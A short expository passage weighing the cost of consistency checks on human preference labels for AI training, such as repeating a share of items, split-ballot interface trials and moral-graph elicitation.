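The practical objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a company can't run every check on every label, but reply that a small set of repeated items or a few targeted tests would be informative. Repeating 5% of the items under a $500,000 contract would cost about $25,000. If the contract covered 50,000 labels, the 2,500 repeats would measure a switching rate of 12% to within about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if a few raters supplied most of the repeats.

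A harder version of the objection is that the same money could buy more labels or better raters, and nobody has shown that these checks produce a better model. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the minimum useful investment is unknown. A split-ballot trial is easier to justify than filtering out inconsistent raters, because buying more labels doesn't correct a biased interface. A company with little money could limit the trial to topics where it expects disagreement.

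The richer methods are harder to scale. The moral graph took each participant a median of 15 minutes, enough time to make more than 100 of the kidney choices. Spending that long seems reasonable for settling a principle that will apply to thousands of conversations about dementia, but not for labeling each conversation.
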